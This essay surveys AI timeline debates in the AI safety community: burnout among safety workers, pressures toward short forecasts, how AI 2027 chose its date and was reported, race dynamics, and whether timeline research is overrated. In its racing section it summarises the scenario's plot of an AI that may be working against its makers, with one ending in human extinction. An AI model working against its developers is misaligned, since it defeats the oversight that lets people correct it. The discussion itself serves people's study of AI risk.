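In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described a survey of people working on AI, other existential risks and animal welfare. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt, while 52% said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive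 disorder.

People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. The published results also don't separate AI safety workers from animal welfare workers, or people who expect AI soon from people who don't. They suggest that strain is common in these jobs, but not that short timelines cause it.

In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving found the rates high even allowing for this (Hazell, 2026). A reader doubted that AI safety was unusual and used an AI model to find figures for early-career academics.

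| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students often had such thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of doctoral students had significant symptoms of depression, in a meta-analysis |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the COVID pandemic |
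| Considered leaving | 45%, including those who considered cutting back | 51% of 7,600 postdocs, because of mental health concerns related to work |

The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. Another reader argued that academics are badly paid and have little job security, so similar rates in a well-funded field suggest that the work itself adds strain. But many AI safety workers also move from one short fellowship or grant to the next, and the first reader could not find a count of how many have stable jobs.

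People in the field describe how urgency could add to ordinary job stress. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) recounts a summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workspace shared by many safety organizations. One newcomer burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from personal life, and was surrounded by people who talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior program manager suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping.

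In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats AI safety workers also reports problems specific to the group besides a fear of doom. But therapists see the people who seek help, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common these problems are.

Timelines affect some people's mood directly. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that it had been really nice, psychologically, to have his timelines lengthen after several years in which they hadn't, though they have since shortened again. But some people in Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health. Someone who is frightened by AI may therefore feel worse if she leaves the field, because she would still believe AI is dangerous but no longer feel that she was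 doing something about it.

### Savings and children

People also weigh short timelines in private decisions. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that some people have to decide whether to delay or skip having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a longtime member of the rationalist community, which has close ties to AI safety, reports hearing people ask whether it is ethical to have children who may not grow up. He has also heard people say there is no point in saving for retirement. These remarks don't show how many people have acted on such beliefs.

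A high chance of early AI is a weak reason to save nothing. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is only a 30% chance that she will need money for an ordinary retirement. If each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being, she should plan for about 30% of the retirement spending she would otherwise aim for. She can also save more later if AI doesn't arrive. Having children is harder to postpone, because someone who waits ten years may no longer be able to.

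### Fear, hurry and judgment

Greenberg describes constant alertness as a state that prepares people for drastic action. It helps in an emergency, but he thinks it harms body and mind if it never stops. Valentine compares a burning house, where people should be alarmed, with a house sinking into quicksand over decades, where alarm leaves everyone exhausted and just as trapped.

Alarm can also draw attention to the wrong information. Greenberg has a friend who is afraid of flying and flies only after checking that the weather is perfect. The friend never learns that flying is safe, because he learns from each flight only that it is safe if he checks. Greenberg thinks compulsive news reading is similar, and guesses that at least 97% of the time an alarming article reminds people of a danger they already knew about. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about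 AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that people are drawn to debating dates because it feels like a game with a right answer. She says most changes in the forecasts shouldn't affect anyone who has a strong plan.

At Constellation, some senior people were remarkably effective in a crisis but much less reliable otherwise, giving junior colleagues unclear instructions and forgetting tasks that weren't urgent. A field that believes everything is an emergency might reward this pattern, but so might any young field with inexperienced managers. Valentine makes the more serious charge that he has seen fear lead to manipulation, deceit about what projects were for, and a belief that the ends justify the means. He says his own past isn't spotless.

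These are personal observations, and none of them measures whether people who expect AI soon make worse decisions. Evidence about people who have to choose within minutes doesn't easily apply to them either. Someone with one minute to decide can't look anything up, but a researcher who expects AI in three years can still spend a week testing her plan. That week is about 0.6% of the time she has left, so it is worth spending if it makes the rest of her work even 1% more useful. A deadline years away seldom justifies skipping a check, though a frightened person may feel that it does.

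Urgency can also sharpen thinking, as Greenblatt argues when he recommends concrete near-term work. One of Valentine's readers said he had never managed to work harder just by deciding to, but got much more done when he had an outside deadline, such as guests arriving for an event. With a deadline like that, he knows what to finish and when he can stop, which he wouldn't know just from believing that the world may end in a few years.

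### Incentives to predict early arrival

In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor called the spread of short timelines a scam. She argued that social and financial pressures pushed estimates toward shorter timelines. She didn't think most people were consciously lying, and she didn't rule out AGI within 20 years.

Money was one such pressure. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that a project could simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union later backed the Human Brain Project with more than a billion euros. Fear of rivals was another. When Japan began an ambitious AI program in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat from Japan to win government support, according to colleagues quoted in the *New York Times* ten years later.

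Taylor also thought the field discouraged doubt. Colleagues shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he criticized AI research in 1965. More recently, researchers had told the critic Gary Marcus to propose a solution instead of pointing out what deep learning couldn't do. Taylor argued that if critics may speak only when they have a better way to build AI, the public will hear only competing stories about how AI might come soon. Some people in AI safety also said they expected AI early for secret reasons that nobody else could check.

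Many readers objected. One said that the word "scam" blurred the difference between lying and honest bias, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressure towards long timelines. Another pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the most prominent AI researchers, had all said that AGI was far away. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had good reason to avoid hype. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose reply to Marcus was one of Taylor's examples, said that she had quoted him out of context and that he was a skeptic about AGI. Taylor added a note to the essay.

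Readers also defended some of the secrecy, because a detailed argument that AI is close might show someone how to build it. As a compromise, one suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they are holding back. Others could then decide how far to trust them, though no one could check the hidden reasoning.

Taylor's essay makes a good case that the pressures exist, but it can't show how much they moved anyone's estimate or whether opposite pressures were stronger. Six years later, one reader wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that most others underrated it. Cotra's 2020 forecast predicted a later date than most current ones, but that is weak evidence against Taylor, since the same pressures could be distorting the current forecasts. The performance of AI systems since 2019 is better evidence, and it counts against those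 who expected little from deep learning.

A group can also mislead itself without anyone exaggerating. Suppose ten forecasters have medians from 2030 to 2045, and the two with the earliest dates write the most widely read stories. A newcomer may conclude that the whole field expects AI in 2030. In a reply to Valentine, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines, but thought there was a reasonable case for this because early scenarios are the ones that require action now. Another reader answered that short forecasts spread because they are exciting, which is unlikely to give them the right amount of extra attention. As a remedy, one of Taylor's readers had suggested estimating how likely each date is before deciding how much weight to give it.

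### Valentine's 2028 test

Valentine suspected that fear was making the danger seem ever closer. He compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to keep rising. He speculated that some people carry distress from early childhood that they can express only by describing the world as terrifying, and that they reinforce one another's alarm. He accepted that AI might be a real danger and didn't ask anyone to stop working on it. But he asked people to reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 still felt basically as it had in 2025.

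Habryka replied that 2028 was the wrong year, because most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. He estimated that about 80% of registered predictions would not have been proven wrong by then. Valentine said he hadn't known this, and asked what else people could observe by 2028 if distress was driving these beliefs.

One reader proposed testing whether emotion is driving a group's focus by comparing how much attention a topic gets with how much it matters for strategy. The reader argued that timelines are more gripping than useful, so a group that discusses them constantly is probably responding to emotion, while a group that works hard on interpretability probably isn't. The reader guessed that most people in AI safety were in the first group. A group can run this test at any time, but whoever rates the topics' importance would have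 to avoid being swayed by the same emotions.

Valentine's condition now looks unlikely to be met, since AI already does far more of the work at AI companies than it did in 2025. His psychological theory could still be true, because distressed people can be right about a danger. For the same reason, evidence for the theory wouldn't show that AI is safe.

### Working fast for several years

Another of Valentine's readers thought he had the order backwards, and that most people should relax now and sprint when the end is near. The value of sprinting depends heavily on when AI arrives. Suppose a researcher can work 50 hours a week indefinitely, or 70 hours a week for two years before she burns out and leaves the field. If AI arrives in two years, sprinting gets 40% more work done. If it arrives in six, sprinting gets less than half as much done as the slower pace. If every hour is equally useful,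 she should sprint only if she gives the two-year date more than an 80% chance. If her work does three times as much good when AI arrives in two years, the threshold is about 57%.

Not everyone who works 70 hours a week burns out, and Valentine's readers disagreed about how many do. One claimed that output suffers badly after 40 hours a week and that people can exceed this for only about 12 weeks, but cited no study. Another had kept up such hours for much longer. A third thought the research justified only a weak presumption against long hours, and that personal experience could easily overturn it, but would still bet against organizations that expect everyone to work more than 60. Taking extra holiday is a precaution that uses less working time than shortening every week. Someone who works 48 weeks a year instead of 50 gets as much done if the rest makes her about 4% more productive.

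Greenberg recommends choosing a few trusted news sources and ignoring the rest. He receives one general news story a day, and suggests a similar filter for people who have to follow AI closely. He also advises replacing activities that only look restful, such as scrolling through social media, with ones that people are later glad they did, such as going for a walk. For people who drive themselves with guilt, he suggests trying other motives on small tasks first, because they may have always relied on guilt to get things done. Someone who feels hopeless may do better to start a small, worthwhile activity than to try to reason her way out of despair. Therapists call this behavioral activation, and Greenberg describes it as one of the most effective treatments for depression.

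Friends outside the field can help in another way. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that people who knew a worker before she joined may notice changes in her reasoning or behavior that her colleagues miss. They can do this even if they know nothing about AI.

Organizations can set clear expectations, train managers and stop treating overwork as a sign of commitment. One of Hazell's readers, from another safety-critical industry, found that regular meetings with people doing the same job at other organizations made the work easier to bear, though the meetings were meant to solve technical problems. Offering more therapy may not be enough. A coach who had worked with effective altruists for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences, and Hazell hadn't found directories of therapists very helpful.

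Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs peer-support groups based on cognitive behavioral therapy, says its program could add four to eight productive hours a week. That would be 8–16% of a 50-hour week. By comparison, Hazell asked an AI model for a rough estimate of the average loss from mental health problems across AI safety, and it gave 6–7% of output. People who join such a group probably have more to gain than average, but the organization's own staff made the claim and gave no comparison with similar people who didn't take part. The program is free, so a tired researcher risks little by trying it. An employer could learn more by offering places to half the applicants at random and comparing the two groups' work six months later.

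## What publicizing short timelines does to credibility and to racing

People who expect AI soon also have to decide whether to tell the public. If the year they name passes without the AI they predicted, listeners may stop trusting them and everyone else who worries about AI. Governments and companies that believe them may hurry to build the technology before their rivals do. *AI 2027* raised both worries, and almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

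### Why the story kept 2027

In *AI 2027*, AI can do all of a leading company's coding by March 2027 and is superintelligent by December. But when the team published the story in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was nearly finished. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would give AI about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that fast.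 One co-author later added that the team wanted the story to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that showing people how soon things could get crazy may also have been a reason.

A detailed story tends to move faster than its writers' median forecast because delays are hard to write into it. Suppose a project has three stages, each with an independent 30% chance of running late. The most likely single outcome is that no stage runs late (34%), but there is a 66% chance that at least one will. Other details have the same problem. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team forced itself to pick specific goals for the AI in the story, though it gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

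One reader found the choice of 2027 for the title a bit disingenuous and would have preferred a year between 2028 and 2030. The reader feared that once 2027 had passed, people would say the tech world is always wrong and miss the point. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Both views are reasonable, but far more people will remember the title than the explanation of it.

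### How the press reported it

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", was typical. The AI Futures Project complained that some articles implied the team had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's median-based results, or mistook Lifland's settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's views.

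Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* went further, claiming that the team had predicted humanity's destruction by April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030, but anyone who read the article would think the forecast had slipped by seven.

The project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

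The forecasts soon moved the other way. By April, the AI Futures Project had shifted Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in August, and the biggest change followed in November.

### How the scenario has done so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace the team had predicted. For example, the team had expected the best score on a popular coding benchmark to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

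In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, that period would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team estimated that it would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grade depends on some judgment calls. The team grouped the 15 predictions by category so that the seven about computing power wouldn't dominate. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. The team also found an error in its published graph of the length of coding tasks AI can handle. Actual progress matched the corrected line almost exactly, but was only two thirds as fast as the published line.

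The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. It acknowledged that some were easy because they were already true when it published. Others were vague. One reader pointed out that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without defining the word. Decent accuracy about 2025 is also weak evidence for the most dramatic part of the story, because Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026.

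### What happens if 2027 passes quietly

Ord expects some people to write off the forecasters, and perhaps the wider community, if 2027 passes without AI transforming the world. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will understand it as a median. Nobody yet knows how the public will react, because 2027 hasn't begun.

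The damage should depend on how confident listeners thought the forecaster was. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, so that the probability she gives is correct, or badly wrong, so that the true chance of the event is only 5%. If she gave the event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, the listener's trust should fall from 50% to about 42%. If the listener believed she had given it 90%, trust should fall to about 10%. The press reports that turned a most likely year into a firm prediction may therefore do more harm than the miss itself.

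In November 2026, the group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. If 2027 passes without major AI advances, and a deliberate slowdown isn't the reason, that would be stronger evidence against this forecast than against the original scenario.

Research on false alarms in other fields is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of people in the southeastern United States, found that the local false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people reported taking shelter. Most respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Casualties are a more direct measure than self-reported behavior, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other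 ways.

Forecasts of transformative AI are more like long-range earthquake forecasts than tornado warnings, which come often enough for people to learn how reliable they are. In the 1980s, American seismologists predicted with about 95% confidence that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, California, by 1993. It came in 2004. The miss hurt confidence in the prediction method, but when the earthquake came, the instruments scientists had installed to observe it recorded it in great detail. Preparations for transformative AI to arrive early could similarly stay useful if it arrives late, even if the people who asked for them lose some credibility.

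### How a near date can start a race

A belief that AI is near encourages racing only in combination with other beliefs. Suppose a government is deciding whether to skip safety tests to get ahead of a rival. To use invented numbers, winning is worth 100 to the government, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth -100. If it does the tests and avoids disaster, it has a 50% chance of winning.

| What the government believes | Chance of winning if it races and avoids disaster | Chance of disaster if careful / if racing | Value of being careful | Value of racing |
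|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is far away | 51% | 5% / 10% | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| AI is near | 70% | 5% / 10% | 42.5 | 53 |
| AI is near and racing is very dangerous | 70% | 5% / 30% | 42.5 | 19 |
| The same, but the rival will race anyway | 70% | 25% / 30% | 12.5 | 19 |

A few months gained now hardly affect who wins if AI is far away, so the government should do the tests. If AI is near, those months could decide the outcome, and racing becomes the better choice. If the government then learns that racing is very dangerous, caution is best again. But if it expects its rival to race regardless, its own caution removes little of the danger, and it should race too.

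An agreement could get both sides out of this trap, but a near date leaves less time to negotiate one and build ways to verify it. Each side may also take the other's spending as proof of racing. The incentive to race also depends on the size of the prize, so a government that expects AI to arrive soon but to be an ordinary commercial technology has much less reason to take such risks.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could raise tensions between countries and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even if nobody was seriously racing. They wanted researchers to present AI in ways that encourage cooperation. Their paper came out four years before ChatGPT, so race rhetoric doesn't depend on today's short timelines. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China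 was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that American claims of a race could start one.

### What is known about influence in Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the clearest argument for racing because AGI is near. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and concluded that the United States had to protect its lead over China and that the government would eventually take charge of AGI development.

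Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay in September 2024, so it reached people close to Donald Trump. That November, a congressional commission on China recommended building AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but a commission whose job is to study competition with China could have reached the same conclusion without him.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the eight main predictions in the essay *Situational Awareness* as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. This weakens the essay's case for a race, because a lead is worth less if anyone can download a model nearly as good.

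Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview when he discussed the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. According to Ekko Noticias, he reportedly read the scenario and then urged Pope Leo XIV to take international leadership on AI, though the article misreported the scenario's central claim. If both accounts are right, Vance connected the scenario with both rivalry with China and international cooperation.

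A reader could conclude from the story either that racing is deadly or that China will steal American models unless the United States moves faster. Near the climax, a safety team wants to shelve an AI that may be working against its makers, but a Chinese company is only two months behind and a pause could let it take the lead. In one ending, the race leads to human extinction.

None of this shows that either publication changed American policy. The American export controls on chips, for example, came before both. But short timelines are also a large part of why Amodei and more than a thousand AI company employees asked for ways to slow AI down. Publicity could plausibly feed a race, but how much it has done so is unknown.

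### The case for speaking anyway

A government can't prepare for AI arriving early if it hears nothing about the possibility. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. Officials have little reason to ask for such a plan if the people who expect a crisis keep quiet.

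Short timelines would also still make the news if safety researchers kept quiet about them. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a public goal of a truly automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he admits the company may completely fail to meet it. If independent forecasters stayed silent, the public would hear about short timelines mainly from people selling AI. Their silence could still make some difference, because an independent forecaster may convince officials who would dismiss the same date from a chief executive as advertising.

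Public forecasts can also earn trust, because people can later check whether they were right. Kokotajlo's credibility comes partly from a 2021 essay predicting the next five years of AI. He was wrong about some things, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came, but according to Astral Codex Ten, most of the essay held up remarkably well.

Forecasters also owe the public honest forecasts. A forecaster who gives a later date than she believes, whether to protect her reputation or to avoid starting a race, keeps others from making decisions with the best information available. If they find out, they will have good reason to distrust her next forecast. But honesty doesn't require her to put the most alarming year in a title, and she can also truthfully say that racing would be dangerous.

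### Ways to state an uncertain date

The table shows several ways of stating Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast of when AI will be as good as top experts. The last row gives Ord's suggested wording for leading forecasters as a group. The lowest and highest of the three percentiles are estimates based on Kokotajlo's published probabilities.

| Form | What the audience hears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
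| Most likely year | 2028 | He thought it probably wouldn't happen by then |
| Median | 2030 | Many people will hear "between 2029 and 2031" |
| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | About 2028, 2030 and 2036 | Some people find three dates confusing |
| Chance in each presidential term | 28% in this one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later | Works best for Americans |
| Ord's wording | Forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040 | "Can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30% |

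One reader of Ord's essay proposed the three percentiles, noting that American universities already publish admitted students' test scores as a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Parents and teenagers seem to understand these ranges. Another reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of his friends, but he had also learned that most people found "between 2030 and 2040" pathetically vague.

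Ord's sentence is easy to say, and few people would mistake it for a prediction of a specific year. It would be better if it replaced "can't rule out" with a number, such as "about a one-in-four chance by the end of 2028". A reader of the AI Futures Project post suggested a fixed scale of phrases, so that "likely" always means the same range of probabilities.

The presidential terms are probably best for American officials, because they show how much of the risk falls during a given administration. For a general audience, two dates with plain odds may be enough. Kokotajlo could have said in early 2026 that there was an even chance by 2030 and about a one-in-four chance that it would take until 2036 or later. A journalist might still shorten that to "2030", so forecasters should choose a headline number they are willing to defend on its own.

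## Whether timelines get too much weight

Several people in AI safety think the field puts more effort into estimating, debating and following AI timelines than the effect of timelines on people's choices can justify. A forecaster can spend too much time on a date even if they express its uncertainty perfectly.

The critics can accept that the date matters. Whether AI arrives in ten years or a hundred could decide whether humanity survives, but a researcher who would do the same work in either case gains nothing from knowing which is true. *The Only Important ASI Timeline* goes further, arguing that it makes no difference whether superintelligence arrives in 5 years or 20, as long as it arrives in your lifetime. That may be right about whether to worry, but it is wrong about what to do, because a treaty that takes ten years to bring into force would be ready if superintelligence arrived in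 20 years but not if it arrived in 5.

Following timelines too closely can also lead people to change plans too often. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has seen people drop projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker. She thinks they forget that a project does some good before its peak. Suppose a project would do 2 units of good in 2027, 4 in 2028 and 6 in 2029. Someone who stays with it will have done 6 units by the end of 2028 and 12 by the end of 2029. Someone who drops it, spends the first half of 2027 searching and then finds a project that does 4 units a year will also have done 6 by the end of 2028, but only 10 by the end of 2029.

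### Brundage's argument and the replies

The most detailed case against timeline research is Miles Brundage's *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). Brundage had worked on AI policy for about a decade, including some four years at OpenAI. His main argument has four steps:

1. People already have enough evidence to take AGI seriously.
2. Slightly more and better evidence of the same kind probably won't persuade those who still don't.
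3. Even people who believe a forecast often can't do much with it.
4. Most of the actions worth taking are the same for any reasonable range of dates.

He also mentions, as a weaker reason, that too much speculation about dates could harm the reputation of effective altruists.

Readers challenged the second step with their own experience. One knew people who had been unconcerned about AI until they read Cotra's forecast and Karnofsky's posts. These convinced them more than descriptions of the alignment problem had. But those forecasts already existed, so their effect doesn't show that another one would persuade many more people.

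Brundage supports the third step with an example from his time at OpenAI. He and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to coordinate with other organizations and study each system's risks once it existed, and he thinks nobody could have anticipated some of those risks. This is only one insider's experience, but it is evidence against relying on forecasts of specific capabilities as well as forecasts of AGI.

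The fourth step drew the most objections. Brundage lists actions worth taking on any timeline, including assessing risks more rigorously, getting competent people into companies and governments, and starting serious regulation. One reader agreed that such broad goals hardly depend on when AI arrives but said that specific actions often do. About once a week, this reader ended up saying "it all depends on AI timelines" in conversations about careers or building the AI safety community. For example, if AI is coming soon, community builders should look for promising technical researchers, while a later date leaves more time to build up a policy field.

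Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that timelines can also determine how much to spend. When an expensive project helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies spending twice as much for the same result. His examples included funding a leading AI company whose approach to safety a donor preferred, which could use up all the money effective altruists had. Brundage doubted that such projects were as sensitive to timelines as they seemed, but said he would probably mention them as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay.

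### Wentworth's 18-month rule

Seven weeks after Brundage's essay, John Wentworth made a narrower argument in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He estimated that a competent team could build, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea within 18 months. If takeoff is more than 18 months away, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding. New researchers take up to about five years to train, so if takeoff is more than five years away, the field should invest heavily in recruiting and mentoring. Whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away would then affect very few decisions.

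One reader objected that "look for better ideas" is too vague to act on, because some ideas, such as a mathematical definition of agency, are worth pursuing only if there is plenty of time. Wentworth replied that the most important progress comes from solving problems that hold back many approaches at once, and that this work gives useful results along the way. His work on abstraction began as agent foundations but might also help interpretability.

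Another reader, Jacob Cannell, argued that theory usually comes long before engineering. Scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers built their early flyers. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably already exists, so Cannell thought it unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. A researcher who replied to Brundage also saw important differences within Wentworth's "long-term" range. This researcher would scale up the best existing methods with 5 years left, prioritize new concepts with 10, and focus on mentoring and building the field with 20. In this view, the difference between 5 and 10 years matters much more than the difference between 20 and 25.

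*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* accepts most of Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. That position has become easier to hold since 2022, when Wentworth could say that most forecasters were very confident takeoff wouldn't happen within 18 months. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. For anyone who takes that forecast seriously, the date matters under Wentworth's own rule.

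One writer who often publishes timeline estimates similarly thinks it makes little difference whether someone's median is 6 or 15 years away. But in this writer's view, raising the estimated chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could change strategy substantially.

### What can vary while the date stays fixed

Even if everyone knew that AI would match top human experts in 2030, they would still need to know several other things before choosing a plan.

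| What is uncertain | One possibility and a plan for it | Another possibility and a plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Months: have safeguards ready beforehand | Years: leave some work until people can study the first powerful systems |
| How hard alignment is | Today's methods mostly work: get every company to use them | They fail on smarter AI: seek a long halt |
| Who leads | An American company: put safety researchers inside it | A Chinese state project: build contacts with Chinese scientists and officials |
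| Political will | Governments will limit AI: negotiate and prepare inspections | They won't: develop safeguards cheap enough for a company that is racing |
| How capabilities spread | A few companies keep them for years: inspect those companies | Anyone can have them within months: protect hospitals and power grids |
| Warning | A serious but limited accident comes first: have draft laws ready | No accident comes first: persuade leaders without one |

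Greenblatt's Plans A to D, for instance, depend on political will and can apply to AI in 2028 or 2035.

Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, isolates takeoff speed in an essay for Planned Obsolescence by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She then asks how much fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would advance each calendar year, measured in years of progress at the old human pace.

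In a fast view, AI improves itself for months while physical technology barely changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. In what Cotra calls a slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and other hardware, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within a few years. She suspects most skeptics expect AI to speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

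These views lead to very different policies even when they share the same timeline. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leader could probably impose its will on everyone else. Slowing down would also be very valuable, because an extra year or two would let people adjust to one wave of technology before the next arrived. If AI speeds up research only a little, neither is true.

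Takeoff speed also affects who will do the safety research. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* points out that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will probably do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same problems first. Companies would then have commercial reasons to fix some of them, and people worried about AI takeover could concentrate on the rest.

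Campaigners for a pause disagree about how to prepare for a warning, such as a frightening accident. According to one of Elmore's readers, Shulman fears that pushing for a pause too early could make people less willing to accept one when it matters most. Elmore thinks an accident would help mainly if people already knew about the idea of a pause and could see how it would have prevented the accident. Another of her readers thought campaigners do need to study timelines, because they have to judge whether accidents will come before AI is too powerful to stop and how fast to spend their money.

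A plan that doesn't depend on timelines can still fail for other reasons. Brundage recommended getting well-meaning people into AI companies whatever the timeline. One of his readers believed humanity was hopelessly far from knowing how to align AI, and guessed that most efforts to place such people in important AI companies had done more harm than good. The two could agree on a 2030 timeline and still disagree about this recommendation.

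### The date as a clue to everything else

The main reply to the critics is that the arrival date correlates with most of these variables. Daniel Paleka told Wentworth that dangerous AI will probably resemble current models if it arrives within ten years. If it arrives in 10 to 30 years, it may have a different design, and today's interpretability methods could fail completely on it. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor associate early arrival with a fast takeoff and American leadership. Cotra likewise thinks later arrival probably goes with a slower takeoff.

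Wentworth answered that researchers should study those other variables directly rather than infer them from the date, because the design that takes off first largely determines the date. Adam Jermyn replied that the date can also affect the design. For example, if humanity lost the ability to make chips, current methods would stall and researchers would have time to invent more efficient ones. Wentworth said he would probably accept a version of this argument. Thane Ruthenis warned that studying which design will take off first could give AI companies ideas for improving their models.

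Forecasters can't completely separate takeoff speed from timelines, because takeoff speed depends on the time between two milestones. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive and when AI will match top experts at everything, so it is studying takeoff as well as timelines.

### How much a forecast is worth

A forecast is worth how much more a person can expect to achieve with it than without it. Suppose a hypothetical funder thinks AI has a 30% chance, an invented figure, of arriving early and can choose Plan S, which suits short timelines, or Plan L, which suits long ones.

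| | If AI arrives early (30%) | If it arrives late (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Plan L | 3 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Plan R, a robust plan | 9 | 6 | 6.9 |

If only S and L are available, she should choose L. If she knew for certain when AI would arrive, she would choose S in the early case and L in the late one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. Perfect knowledge is worth 2.1 units to her. If Plan R is also available, she can expect 6.9 without knowing the date, so perfect knowledge is worth only 0.3.

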